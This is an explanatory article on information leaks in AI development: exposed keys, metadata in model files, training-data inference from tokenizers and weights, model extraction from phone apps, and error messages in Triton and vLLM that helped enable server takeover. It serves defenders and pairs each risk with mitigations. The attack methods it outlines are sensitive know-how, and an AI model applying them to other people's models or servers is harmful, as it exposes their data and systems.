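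Storage mistakes at other AI developers exposed more sensitive material. In 2020 Microsoft's AI researchers published a link on GitHub so that others could download some of their files, and it stayed there until Wiz discovered the problem in 2023. Cloud storage links can carry their own permissions, so anyone with the link can get in without a password. This one covered the entire storage account instead of the intended files, which exposed 38 terabytes of data, including backups of employees' computers. In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek left a database on the internet without a password, and its records included users' chatbot conversations.

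None of these leaks required a clever attack, because Anthropic's system had an unsafe default, Microsoft's link granted too much access, and DeepSeek's database required no authentication. Finding such mistakes used to take patience, but Nolan notes that AI coding tools can now write scripts that search for exposed files and can spot patterns in file names that a person might miss.

### How to close these channels

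A team should scan its repositories for secrets before publishing new code, and scan the full history at least once. The Wiz study suggests also searching forks, gists, workflow logs and notebook outputs, and checking that the scanner recognises keys for the AI services the team uses. A company that issues its own keys should make sure scanners recognise those too, as LangChain's and ElevenLabs' leaks show. Private repositories need the same scans, because GitGuardian found them about six times more likely than public ones to contain secrets, and one wrong setting can make a private repository public.

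Employees' personal accounts are harder to check because a company has no general right to inspect them. It can ask new staff to keep work and personal code in separate accounts, and explain the reason. It can also search the accounts' public content, as an attacker would. About 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data began in chat and other collaboration tools, so a scan limited to code will miss many of them. Hosted demos can also leak tokens.

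Scanners will always miss some keys, so each key should give as little access as possible, for as short a time as possible. A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old commit. A key that can only read one dataset limits the damage while it works. If the unnamed company's Hugging Face token had given access to only one model, the deleted fork would have exposed one private model instead of about 1,000. Long-lived credentials still made up about 60% of the policy violations that GitGuardian found, probably because a permanent key is easier to set up.

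For released software, the safest control is an *allowlist*, a list of the only files that may go into the package. A list of files to exclude fails whenever a tool creates a new kind of file that nobody thought to add. With an allowlist, forgetting a needed file usually stops the product from running, so someone will notice the mistake before it reaches customers. The npm registry supports both kinds of list, and InfoQ recommends a trial run of the packaging command to see what a release would contain.

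The trial run should be automatic so that it catches what a busy person forgets. The release process can compare the list of files with the previous version's and stop if a new one appears. It can also limit the package's size, which would very likely have caught a sudden extra 59.8 megabytes. The checks should cover the finished package as well as the source folder, because the bundler may have created the unwanted file. The same applies to container images and to model files, whose metadata can hold private details.

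Storage should be private unless someone deliberately makes a file public. A shared link should give access only to the files the recipient needs, and it should expire. The simplest test is to open a file's address from a computer outside the company without logging in, then try to list everything else stored in the same place.

If a key does leak, the order of the response matters:

1. Revoke the key at the service that issued it, even if this interrupts a product for a while.
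2. Check the service's access records for use by strangers, going back to the first commit that contained the key and not just to the day someone noticed it.
3. Issue a new key with a shorter life and fewer permissions, and store it outside the code.
4. Clean the repository, its history and any logs.

Teams often start with the last step, removing the exposed key from view, because the exposure is embarrassing. But this can take hours, and the key still works during that time. Removing the key from view may also make the problem seem solved, so nobody revokes it. The person who finds a leaked key is often an outsider, so a company should publish a security contact and make sure somebody reads the messages.

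## What does a model file reveal to whoever downloads it?

Some teams publish their models, often on Hugging Face, and others ship them inside phone apps. Anyone who gets the files can study them for as long as they like without the owner noticing. Besides the weights, configuration and tokenizer, the model folder often contains files left over from training. Anyone can read the configuration and leftover files with a text editor or a short script. The tokenizer and weights take more work to analyze, but they contain information about the training data that the team can't simply delete.

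### The configuration file

A model's configuration file lists its dimensions, because software needs them to rebuild the network before loading the weights. The file for the open model DeepSeek V3 lists 61 layers, a hidden dimension of 7,168 (the length of the internal vector from which the model computes its logits) and 256 experts, of which the model picks 8 for each token. It also contains the label "deepseek_v3", which the software uses to choose the right code.

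That label embarrassed the Japanese company Rakuten in March 2026. Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0, part of a government-backed programme, as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. The press release credited the open-source community but did not mention DeepSeek, according to KOCPC. Coinlive reports that people who opened the model's configuration file on Hugging Face found "deepseek_v3" in it, and that the model's size and context length also matched DeepSeek V3.

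This shows only that the two models have the same architecture. A company could train its own weights from scratch in someone else's design, although that would be very expensive at this size. Comparing the weights gives better evidence. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) does this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated random ones. For seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, the score was always at least 0.99. It was between 0.20 and 0.60 for specialist models with far more additional training.

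Editing the label would therefore not hide a base model whose weights are public. The comparison has to measure similarity, because looking for identical weights finds almost nothing. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports that only 2 of the 339 blocks of numbers in one Qwen model were unchanged after instruction tuning, and none of the 291 in a Llama model.

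### A file header, line by line

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples fine-tunes a model by *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap and popular method. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W as it is, trains two much thinner matrices B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

The two thin matrices share a short side, whose length is called the *rank*. The thin matrices for all the layers together form an *adapter*, a small file that works only with the right base model.

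The bank saves its adapter as a safetensors file, a common format for weights. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the layout: a readable header gives the name, shape, number type and position of each matrix, and the raw numbers follow. The header can also hold free-form notes. This invented one is shorter than a real header but otherwise typical:

```
{
  "__metadata__": {
    "format": "pt",
    "base_model": "/home/p.okafor/models/openbase-7b-v2",
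    "train_file": "/mnt/lending/complaints_2025_q3.jsonl",
    "num_examples": "1840",
    "finished": "2026-02-11T23:48:05"
  },
  "layers.31.q_proj.lora_A": {
    "dtype": "BF16",
    "shape": [16, 4096],
    "data_offsets": [0, 131072]
  }
}
```

The "format" line only records that the file came from the machine-learning library PyTorch. The "base_model" line gives the exact base model and version, and its path contains an employee's login name, which may follow the same pattern as the bank's email addresses. The next two lines show that the lending department supplied customer complaints from the third quarter of 2025, and that there were 1,840 examples. These details might interest a journalist more than an attacker. The finishing time matters little by itself, but it could help someone match the model to an announcement or a commit.

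The remaining lines describe one matrix. Layers are numbered from zero, so the model has at least 32 of them. The adapter's rank is 16 and the hidden dimension is probably 4,096. Several well-known open models with seven or eight billion parameters have 32 layers and that hidden dimension, so an outsider could guess at the base model even without the path. The bank can delete the notes, but the file won't load without the names and shapes.

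Adapters for image generators can reveal more, because some training programs copy details of the training set into the file's header. Hobbyists and artists train many of these adapters on small sets of captioned pictures. A free tool, *lora inspector*, prints the most common caption tags, the names of the training folders and the number of images in them. If someone named a folder after the person in the pictures, anyone who downloads the adapter can read that name.

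### Other leftovers from training

Training software also saves its own settings. Hugging Face's library puts them in a file called training_args.bin, which it can upload with the model. SBERT's *Training Arguments*, the documentation for a related library, lists settings for the path to the checkpoint from which training resumed, the name of the online repository and an access token for it. That path might include the name of an unreleased project. A team that supplied a token through these settings should check whether the saved file contains it, and cancel the token if it does.

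People can publish training_args.bin without meaning to. In the forum thread *This model has one file that has been marked as unsafe*, a beginner who had followed an official tutorial noticed it only when the model's page showed a warning about its format, which can run code on the computer of anyone who opens the file. The folder may also contain training logs, whose default names have often included the name of the computer that produced them.

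A checkpoint made for resuming training also contains the state of the *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts the weights. This state isn't needed to run the model. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, which show how the weight was changing late in training. In the table where a model looks up each token, these averages can be exactly zero for tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. An outsider could work out much of the vocabulary of the bank's complaints from this.

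### What the order of a tokenizer's merges reveals

Most language models use a *byte-pair encoding* tokenizer. To train one, a program splits a large sample of text into single bytes, which for plain English means single characters. It counts every pair of neighbours, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times, producing an ordered list of merges. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) showed that the order reveals the mix of text in the sample, because each merge was the most frequent pair at that point.

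Imagine a tokenizer trained on a mixture of English prose and program code. An outsider who wants to know the share of English, a, counts three pairs in samples of each kind of text. With invented numbers, the counts per 1,000 characters might be:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 2 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 20 |
| i + n | 20 | 5 |

The tokenizer's first merge is t + h. That pair must have been at least as common in the mixture as the semicolon pair:

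30a + 2(1 − a) ≥ 20(1 − a), so a ≥ 0.375

The second merge is the semicolon pair, which must have been at least as common as i + n:

20(1 − a) ≥ 20a + 5(1 − a), so a ≤ 0.43

Just two merges put the share of English between 37.5% and about 43%. A real tokenizer has many thousands of merges, and each one gives an inequality for every pair it beat. With more than two sources, the rule for each merge m and rival pair p is:

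Σ_i a_i c_i(m) ≥ Σ_i a_i c_i(p)

Here a_i is the share of source i, and c_i is the count of a pair in a sample of that source after all earlier merges. The outsider's samples are not the original training text, so some inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that violate the inequalities least.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves on known mixes, 100 for each setting, with 10 gigabytes of text per tokenizer. With ten languages in the mix, the root-mean-square error was roughly 0.015 percentage points per language. The error was a little over one point for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which are harder to tell apart because they share most of their vocabulary. When the researchers deliberately used Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers trained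 on general web text, the error for ten languages rose to almost two points, which is still accurate enough to be useful.

Hayase and colleagues then analysed commercial tokenizers, which companies often publish so that customters can estimate the cost of a request, even when the model itself is secret. They estimated that code made up about 63% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57.5% for an early Claude tokenizer. They put non-English text at 39% for GPT-4o, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5. Llama 3's merge list began with GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges, which showed that Meta had started from that tokenizer.

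These figures describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the first Llama model's data, but the method estimated 23% for the tokenizer's data. The researchers suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix. A competitor might still learn about a company's priorities, such as which languages it plans to support. An attacker would mainly use the figures to choose which kinds of text to test for membership.

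Later work tests whether a tokenizer was trained on a particular dataset. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), the attacker trains many small tokenizers, some with the suspected dataset and some without, and looks for distinctive tokens that appear only in those trained with it. One of OpenAI's tokenizers contains tokens unique to Reddit. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) measures how heavily the dataset uses the target tokenizer's rare tokens, and compares the result with the same measurement for tokenizers known to have been trained without that dataset. Both methods test for a whole dataset rather than one person's record.

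### The strange tokens in gpt-oss

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports that over 40% of the longer Chinese tokens used by GPT-4o and several later OpenAI models refer to pornography or online gambling. The tokenizer's training data must have included a lot of spam. From the position of one such token in the vocabulary, the researchers estimated that pages related to a single adult performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's training data. This estimate is much less certain because it assumes that the model and the tokenizer were trained on similar text.

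In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models, which gave outsiders another way to investigate. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the training data only as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and says the models use an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer.

A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* measured the length of each row in gpt-oss. About 936 rows were very short, probably because those tokens never occurred in training and a routine step called weight decay had shrunk their numbers. The non-English tokens with the longest rows included the names of Chinese adult and lottery websites.

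The analysis then tested whether several models, including GPT-5, could translate 50 of these Chinese tokens and name the language of each. GPT-5's weights are secret, but it uses the same tokens. The models reliably translated some phrases and consistently failed on others. Anthropic's Claude 4, which uses a different tokenizer, got them all right, so the phrases were not especially hard. A model isn't given the individual characters inside a token, so a correct answer suggests that the token appeared in its training data.

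The source of the phrases is less clear. It may be GitHub, which hosts spam and lists of words to block, because the models did better on phrases with more search results there (a rank correlation of 0.45). But phrases that are common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere. The finding shows that publishing one model's weights can help outsiders study a secret model with the same tokenizer, though it doesn't make GPT-5 easier to attack in any obvious way.

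### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

When the base model is public, anyone who downloads a fine-tuned version can subtract the base model's weights from it. The difference is the effect of the fine-tuning, which depends on the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this difference to search public text for data that could substitute for the secret training data.

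Their method first labels each candidate text with the fine-tuned model. If the task is sorting news by topic, for example, the model assigns every text a topic. It then works out how training the base model on that text would change the weights, and picks a set B whose combined changes point towards the fine-tuned model. If u(x) is the change from text x, and θ₀ and θ_f are the base and fine-tuned weights, it looks for the set that maximises:

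Σ_{x in B} u(x) · (θ_f − θ₀)

The dot stands for a product that is large when two lists of numbers point the same way. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the method adds one text at a time. Taking the texts with the highest individual scores works badly because those texts tend to be nearly the same.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 model on 10,000 news articles in four categories. They picked 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages as substitutes for the articles. A model trained on these substitutes classified 80% of test articles correctly, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. On a task with 14 categories, the gap between the substitutes and the real data was much wider, 60% compared with 88%. For a small Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, the substitutes gave a perplexity of 2.3 (lower is better),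 compared with 3.3 for random texts and 2.0 for the real data.

The substitutes worked well but were barely more similar to the real data than random texts were, at least in the Llama experiment. A competitor could use them to build a comparable model but would not get the customers' sentences, which querying a model sometimes reveals. The risk is greater if the real data is already online. The selected set came closer to the original as Morris and colleagues mixed more of the real data into the pool of candidates.

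An outsider who only wants to know what a model was trained *for* can use a simpler method. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They compared the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, halfway through the layers and at only the first five tokens of each sample. They then averaged the differences and translated the average into words. They also added the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. For one model that had learned false facts about baking, the translation produced words like "culinary", and adding the average made the model write baking manuals when given unrelated prompts.

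To avoid reading too much into such hints, the researchers had GPT-5 use them to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With the hints, GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models after at most five questions to each pair of models. Without them, it identified 39%, even with 50 questions. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the hints and 1% without.

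These were research models, each trained to have one odd belief or habit. Training for a broader field, which is closer to what the bank would do, left a weaker trace than this narrow training did. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or none. The bank's model card probably mentions mortgages anyway, so the method is more of a concern for a company that publishes a model without wanting to reveal what the model was specialised for. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a related method that compares the two models' logits and ranks the tokens whose scores rose the most.

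Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakens the trace. When there was as much unrelated text as intended material, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. But the models also learned the intended material less well, and one Llama model did so even with one unrelated sample for every ten intended ones.

### Recovering the base model and the size of the dataset

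A company might instead keep its base model secret and publish only fine-tuned versions, perhaps because the base has had no safety training. If it made those versions with LoRA, someone who downloads several of them can recover the base model's weights. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) uses the fact that every version is the same matrix W plus a different low-rank change.

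The method averages all the versions to get a first guess at W. It subtracts this guess from each version and keeps only the strongest components of the difference, up to the adapter's rank, as an estimate of that version's change. It then subtracts each estimate from its version and averages the results to get a better guess, repeating these steps until the guess settles. It needs no training data and does not run the model.

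Five LoRA versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, made with adapters from a public marketplace, were enough to recover the base model almost exactly. Mistral-7B, a language model, took 8 or 12 versions, depending on the type of training. Both base models were already public, so the researchers could check the results. They knew of no company that had released several LoRA versions of a secret base model, so this is a warning about a possible practice. They also knew of no defence against this kind of recovery.

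An adapter can also reveal how much data it was trained on. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) found that Stable Diffusion adapters trained on fewer images contained larger weight changes, probably because the model overfits small sets faster. They trained adapters on sets of known size, then estimated the set size of each new adapter from the most similar ones. The average error was 0.36 images for sets of one to six images, about 1.5 for sets of up to 50, and about 42 for sets of up to 1,000.

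The test was easier than a real case. The largest range had only five possible training-set sizes (1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000), and the reference adapters used the same base model and training procedure as the targets. An outsider would have to guess the procedure or find it in the file's header. The size might still be useful, because someone trying to identify every picture in a training set would know when they had found them all.

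### Cleaning a model before release

A team should build a model release from an allowlist too, in a new folder. The list usually includes only the weights, configuration, tokenizer and model card. It leaves out training arguments, optimizer states, logs and intermediate checkpoints. The team should upload the folder to a new online repository, because some training software uploads a copy every time it saves and, as with code, deleting a file later leaves it in the history.

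The team should then write the weights to a fresh file without the notes in the header, except for the "format" line, which some software expects. Searching the finished files for user names, internal paths and project names will find most of what remains, and loading the model on a computer outside the company's network will show whether the cleaning broke anything. This takes perhaps an hour and removes the information that is easiest to read, but it doesn't change what outsiders can infer from the weights.

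Merging an adapter into the base model removes the separate adapter file and its notes but hides little else. If the base is public, anyone can subtract its weights from the merged model's and recover the product BA, apart from rounding errors. Merging also does not protect a secret base from the recovery method of Horwitz and colleagues, which assumes the adapters have been merged.

To protect people in the training data, the team can train with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models:

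P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(model from D′ is in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. The usual method limits each record's effect on every training step and then adds random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate. If one customer wrote 50 of the complaints, the limit has to apply to the customer rather than to each complaint. Differential privacy would then help to hide whether a particular customer complained, but the model could still reveal facts about the dataset as a whole, such as that the bank trained on complaints.

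### Models inside phone apps

Many phone apps that contain a model do little to protect it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American app stores. Of the apps with machine-learning models, 41% did not protect them at all. Some of the rest shared an encrypted model with other apps. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), the researchers in that study could still extract models from 66% of the apps that did use protection.

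Later studies found the same problem on a larger scale. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes one in which researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Another team built a tool that extracted models and generated scripts for running them, and it succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Converting a model into machine code before shipping it does not reliably protect it either, since one tool recovered 18 common models from such code with 99% accuracy.

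The newest measurement, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (November 2026), is a census of the hundreds of models that Apple includes in its devices' operating systems. These models sort text messages, rank contacts and analyse every photo in the user's library. Apple does not document their file format, and it spreads them across dozens of folders that users can't normally open. Extracting them still took more patience than secret knowledge. The researchers got them from the firmware files that Apple distributes for restoring devices, and from test devices with the usual restrictions removed. The study covers only Apple's own models, so it can't show whether app developers have improved on the 41% from 2020.

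Encryption has the same weakness here as in Cylance's antivirus product, because the phone has to decrypt the model to run it. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) explains that someone with full control of the phone can copy the model when the app loads it into memory. Downloading the model each time instead of storing it fails for the same reason. Encryption does stop people who only unpack the app, which may be enough for a model of modest value.

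Some phones have a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor that even the phone's owner can't inspect. Running the model there would hide it from the owner, but *Amulet* (2025) notes that the environment's memory is often too small for a large model and that it can't make full use of the phone's graphics or AI chips. Some systems therefore protect only a few of the model's layers. A team that can't accept losing the weights should keep the model on a server and put only a replaceable one on the phone. The phone model should never be the only check protecting something valuable, such as an account with face login, because whoever extracts the model can practise fooling it offline.

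## What leaks from hosted demos, logs and error messages?

A model on a server is harder to copy than one inside a phone app, but outsiders may still see the server's error messages and its *log*, a running record of what the program did. The researchers got exact scores from Cylance's verbose log. On a machine-learning server, errors and logs can also contain passwords, file paths and customers' questions.

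Much of this leakage comes from research habits. Researchers want errors to be as detailed as possible when they run their own code, and the same code may go online as a demo a few days later with its debugging settings still on. Popular tools also show detailed errors by default. Streamlit, which turns a Python script into a web page, shows every visitor the full error message and the lines of code that led to it unless the developer changes a setting. An older version of MLflow, a program for managing and serving models, also included such lines of code in its error messages.

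Serving software adds to the problem because it relies on other libraries to open images, decode video and run the model, and each library has its own error messages written for programmers. If the serving software passes these messages on, customers see text that nobody on the team has read.

An error message can expose a password even when the code doesn't contain it. In *Potential security concern with streamlit caching error messages*, the Streamlit user _Senth_N reported that an error on a page showed real database credentials. The script read them from outside the code, as security guides advise, but the function that failed was using a database connection, and the error apparently displayed the connection's details.

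### What a stack trace tells an outsider

Suppose a customer pastes a very long document into the bank's chatbot. The server replies with a *stack trace*, the list of functions that were running when the program failed. This one is invented:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "/home/p.okafor/mortgage-bot/serve.py", line 88, in answer
    reply = model.generate(prompt + question, max_tokens=400)
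  File "/opt/servekit-2.3.1/runner.py", line 412, in generate
    raise ShapeError(self.name, x.shape, self.limit)
ShapeError: model 'openbase-7b-v2-lending' got input of
shape (1, 9120), limit (1, 8192)
```

| Part of the trace | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|
| /home/p.okafor/mortgage-bot/serve.py | An employee's login name, the project's name, and that the service probably runs from someone's home folder |
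| prompt + question | The chatbot has a system prompt |
| max_tokens=400 | Answers stop at 400 tokens |
| servekit-2.3.1 | The serving library and its exact version |
| openbase-7b-v2-lending | The base model, and the department whose data the bank probably used |
| (1, 9120) and (1, 8192) | The length of this input and the longest input the model accepts, in tokens |

The version number is probably the most useful item to an ordinary attacker, who can look up known flaws in version 2.3.1 without sending the bank another request. The lengths also reveal the approximate size of the system prompt, which must be about 420 tokens if the customer's text comes to 8,700 in the base model's public tokenizer. The customer only needed to know that the document was too long.

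### Keys in hosted apps

In *Your Space is My Zone*, the largest study of hosted demos, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined 972,546 public apps: 938,602 on Hugging Face, 25,340 on Replicate and 8,604 on the Chinese site ModelScope. Between September 2024 and December 2025, they collected the apps' source code, container images and descriptions, as far as each platform made them available. They scanned the text files for secrets. To find secrets and user data that apps write to their logs, they used *data-flow analysis*, which traces a value through the code from where it enters to where it leaves.

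The scanner found 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 apps, or about one app in 200. This rate isn't comparable to the 65% that Wiz found among leading AI companies, because Wiz counted a whole company as leaking if it found one key anywhere. The most common types were RSA private keys (662), keys for Alibaba's cloud service (145) and Hugging Face keys (125). Gu and colleagues don't say how many tokens still worked, and some of the RSA keys may be harmless test keys that came with other software.

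Most of the tokens were in source code. Hugging Face scans for secrets itself, but the researchers still found 2,934 different tokens in the code of 3,209 Hugging Face apps. They also found 65 apps on Hugging Face and Replicate that checked a visitor's password against one written in the code. One was a Wichita State University app that helped students choose a major. Anyone who read its code could have opened an administration panel containing students' submissions.

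Container images leaked 357 different tokens on Hugging Face and 393 on Replicate. An image consists of layers, and a file deleted in a later layer remains in the earlier one, just as a deleted line remains in a repository's history. Developers also build their images on top of other people's and inherit their contents. An official Replicate app for fine-tuning models had a Hugging Face token belonging to Replicate's own team in its image. The same token was in the images of 76 other apps, whose developers would not have found it by scanning only the code they had written.

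### How a correctly stored secret reaches a public log

Hugging Face tells developers not to write keys into an app's code but to enter them in the app's settings. This is good advice, but it only protects the key until the app reads it:

1. The developer enters the key in the settings page, and the source code contains only its name.
2. When the app starts, the platform passes the key to it as an *environment variable*, a named value that a program can read from the system around it.
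3. The app reads the key so that it can log in to another service. Inside the program, the key is now ordinary text, and nothing marks it as secret.
4. A line of code prints it. The developer may have added the line to check that the settings loaded, or to record a failed request in full.
5. The platform saves everything the app prints in the runtime log. It could replace known secrets with asterisks first, but Hugging Face did this only for its own tokens.
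6. Someone else reads the log. Hugging Face showed the log button only to an app's developer, but its servers would give the log of any public app to any user who requested it another way.

Gu and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face, which had fixed several other problems they found, but not this one, by the time they wrote. Replicate's logs could also be read without permission, but only by someone who knew the run's random 26-character identifier, which in practice limited access to runs that a developer had shared. The researchers did not confirm any leaked secrets in the Replicate logs available to them. On ModelScope, only an app's administrators could read its logs.

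On Hugging Face, 132,853 apps used stored secrets, and the analysis flagged 936 of them for sending one to the log. This number is easy to misread as 936 leaks. The researchers checked 500 of the flagged cases by hand and confirmed 94, so the tool's *precision*, the share of its warnings that were correct, was:

94 / 500 = 18.8%

At that rate, about 176 of the 936 apps would actually have leaked a secret. Most false alarms came from code that printed only part of a key, such as its first five characters, or printed the key only when a request to another service failed. Counting the second kind as false alarms seems too lenient, since most services eventually fail.

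The tool also missed some leaks. The researchers examined 100 apps that it had not flagged, all of which used secrets, wrote to a log and ran system commands, and found two that leaked a secret. They take this as a sign that the tool missed little, but about 30,000 apps both used secrets and wrote to a log. If 2% of those leaked, the tool would have missed around 600, more than three times the 176 it correctly found. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but 176 shouldn't be taken as an upper limit.

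The confirmed leaks included keys for language-model services, cloud accounts and databases. One app stored its system prompt as a secret, then printed it. A Microsoft demo of its Phi-4 model printed the address of a service on Azure, the company's cloud.

An app can log access tokens even if its developer never wrote code to log them. When someone opens a private Hugging Face app, the platform adds a temporary access token to the end of the web address, and common web servers log the full address of every request by default. The platform also does this for apps in Dev Mode, which lets developers edit a running app. Gu and colleagues found 1,807 public apps with Dev Mode on, 15 of which had these tokens in their logs. A stranger could have used one of those tokens to change the app's code. AutoTrain, Hugging Face's own model-training app, used the same logging default, and users had made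 32,678 public copies of it.

### What visitors typed

Logs also record what users enter. Gu and colleagues identified 9,372 apps that logged user input. In 5,755 of these, the input was a prompt for a language model. Another 138 logged credentials, because some demos ask visitors for their own OpenAI key, and 62 logged medical details such as patients' histories and medication.

These counts are rougher than those for secrets. The researchers had a language model sort the inputs by the names and labels of the text boxes, so the counts describe the information the apps were set up to collect, not what people typed. They also report no precision for this part of the analysis. Still, a visitor can't tell from the page whether an app logs its input or who can read the log.

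A team can therefore disclose its own data through someone else's demo. If an engineer at the bank pastes a customer's complaint into a demo of a new summarising model, the complaint may end up in a stranger's log. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend reading the app's code and then running a private copy. Reading the code first matters because they also found 27 apps with apparent backdoors, and a private copy would include any backdoor in the original.

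### Triton and the name of a memory region

A small fact revealed by an error message was the first step in a possible takeover of Triton, Nvidia's widely used open-source program for running models on servers. Errors usually reveal just one such fact, and teams tend to treat them as minor.

Triton's Python component runs as two processes that exchange data through *shared memory*, a region of memory that both can use. The region has a long random name. Triton also lets customers' programs use shared memory, because this is faster than sending large inputs over a network. A program gives Triton the name of its own region, and Triton reads the input from there and can write the answer back.

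According to Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, an oversized request made Triton return an error message containing the full name of the internal region. Triton did not check whether a region named in a request belonged to the customer, so an attacker who knew this name could have Triton read from and write to the internal region, and so interfere with the data that controlled the server. The random name was in effect the only barrier, although nobody had treated it as a password. Wiz concluded that an attacker without an account could potentially take over the server, steal its models and read customers' data, but it did not publish the last steps of the attack.

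GCVE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025), a copy of the entry in the public register of software flaws, confirms the first part of this account, that a very large request could disclose information in all Triton versions before 25.07. It classes the flaw as an error message containing sensitive information, which is MITRE's *CWE-209* in the standard list of software weaknesses, but doesn't mention the region's name. Two researchers from another company, Sea Security, had also found the leak. The advisory on their finding, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), traces it to the part of Triton that manages shared memory and adds that an attacker could combine it with other flaws to run code with full administrator rights.

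Wiz reported the flaws on May 15, 2025, and Nvidia released the fixes on August 4. Another flaw in the same area became public in September. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, says that in versions before 25.08, an attacker who identified and accessed the Python component's shared memory could corrupt it. An attacker who learned the memory's name could therefore still do damage, even after the name was removed from one error message.

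### vLLM and a memory address

vLLM, another popular open-source program for serving language models, leaked a number instead of a name. The number mattered because of a defence called *address space layout randomisation* (ASLR). Many attacks on software work by overwriting part of its memory, and the attacker usually has to know where in memory certain things are. ASLR puts them in a different place each time the program starts. An attacker who guesses wrong will usually just crash the program.

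vLLM used a library called PIL to open the pictures that customers sent. If a file was not a valid image, PIL raised an error that described the object it had failed to open, including the object's address in memory. Programmers see such descriptions every day and ignore them. But vLLM forwarded the text to the customer, and the address revealed roughly where everything else was.

MITRE's official record, *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), says that the leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker still needed a way to overwrite memory, which a separate flaw in the software that decoded JPEG 2000 images provided. Together, the two flaws could let a stranger run commands on the server. The leak affected vLLM versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1.

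According to GitLab's advisory, the combined attack could take over only vLLM servers that ran a video model. The advisory adds that vLLM requires no login by default, and that the attack could succeed even on a server that required an API key.

The fix was incomplete. vLLM's developers had added a function that removed memory addresses from error messages, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) reports that they applied it in four places. Other parts of the program built their own replies without calling it, including the routes for requests in Anthropic's API format, streamed answers, and live speech recognition. The same kind of damaged image still produced an address in June, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. Version 0.23.1rc0 closed these gaps.

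A leak's severity depends on what other flaws the software has. The first vLLM entry, which took the memory flaw into account, had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The second covered the same kind of leak on its own and scored 5.3. A team can't rely on the lower score, because it doesn't know what other flaws someone will find in its software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of the Triton leak or the first vLLM leak when it assessed them. However, it assessed the vLLM leak only a day after publication, so this is weak evidence that nobody exploited it later.

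### Safer errors

Companies usually limit this leak by giving the customer a short message and keeping the details internal. GitLab's *Generation of error message containing sensitive information* recommends sorting known failures into error codes and giving every request its own number. The bank's chatbot could then reply "Your message is too long. Reference 4471-B." If the customer complains, support staff can look up 4471-B in the log and see the full trace.

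If error messages are too vague, outside programmers can't tell what was wrong with their requests. The team can write specific messages for common mistakes, such as a missing field or an oversized file, and use one general message for everything else. It can publish the limits customers need in its documentation, so that disclosing them is at least a deliberate choice.

Replacing the whole error message is safer than removing the dangerous parts. vLLM's cleaning function removed only memory addresses, so it would have left in a file path or a password. It also helps to pass every reply through a single point, because a programmer who adds a new route may forget to call a cleaning function.

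Streamlit's showErrorDetails setting controls how much of an error visitors see. The value "none" shows them only a general message and keeps the rest in the server's output. Streamlit's staff once told users to set the value to False, but Streamlit now treats False as "stacktrace", which hides the original message but still shows visitors the code. Teams that followed the older advice should check their setting.

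Triton needs a different kind of protection because Nvidia did not design it to face the internet directly. Nvidia's *Secure Deployment Considerations* describes placing Triton behind a gateway that checks who is calling and passes on only valid requests, and advises teams to expose only the features they need. Few outside customers need the shared-memory functions, and blocking them at the gateway would have stopped the attack Wiz described, even if the attacker knew the region's name. The guide also recommends turning off tracing and performance metrics unless the team uses them.
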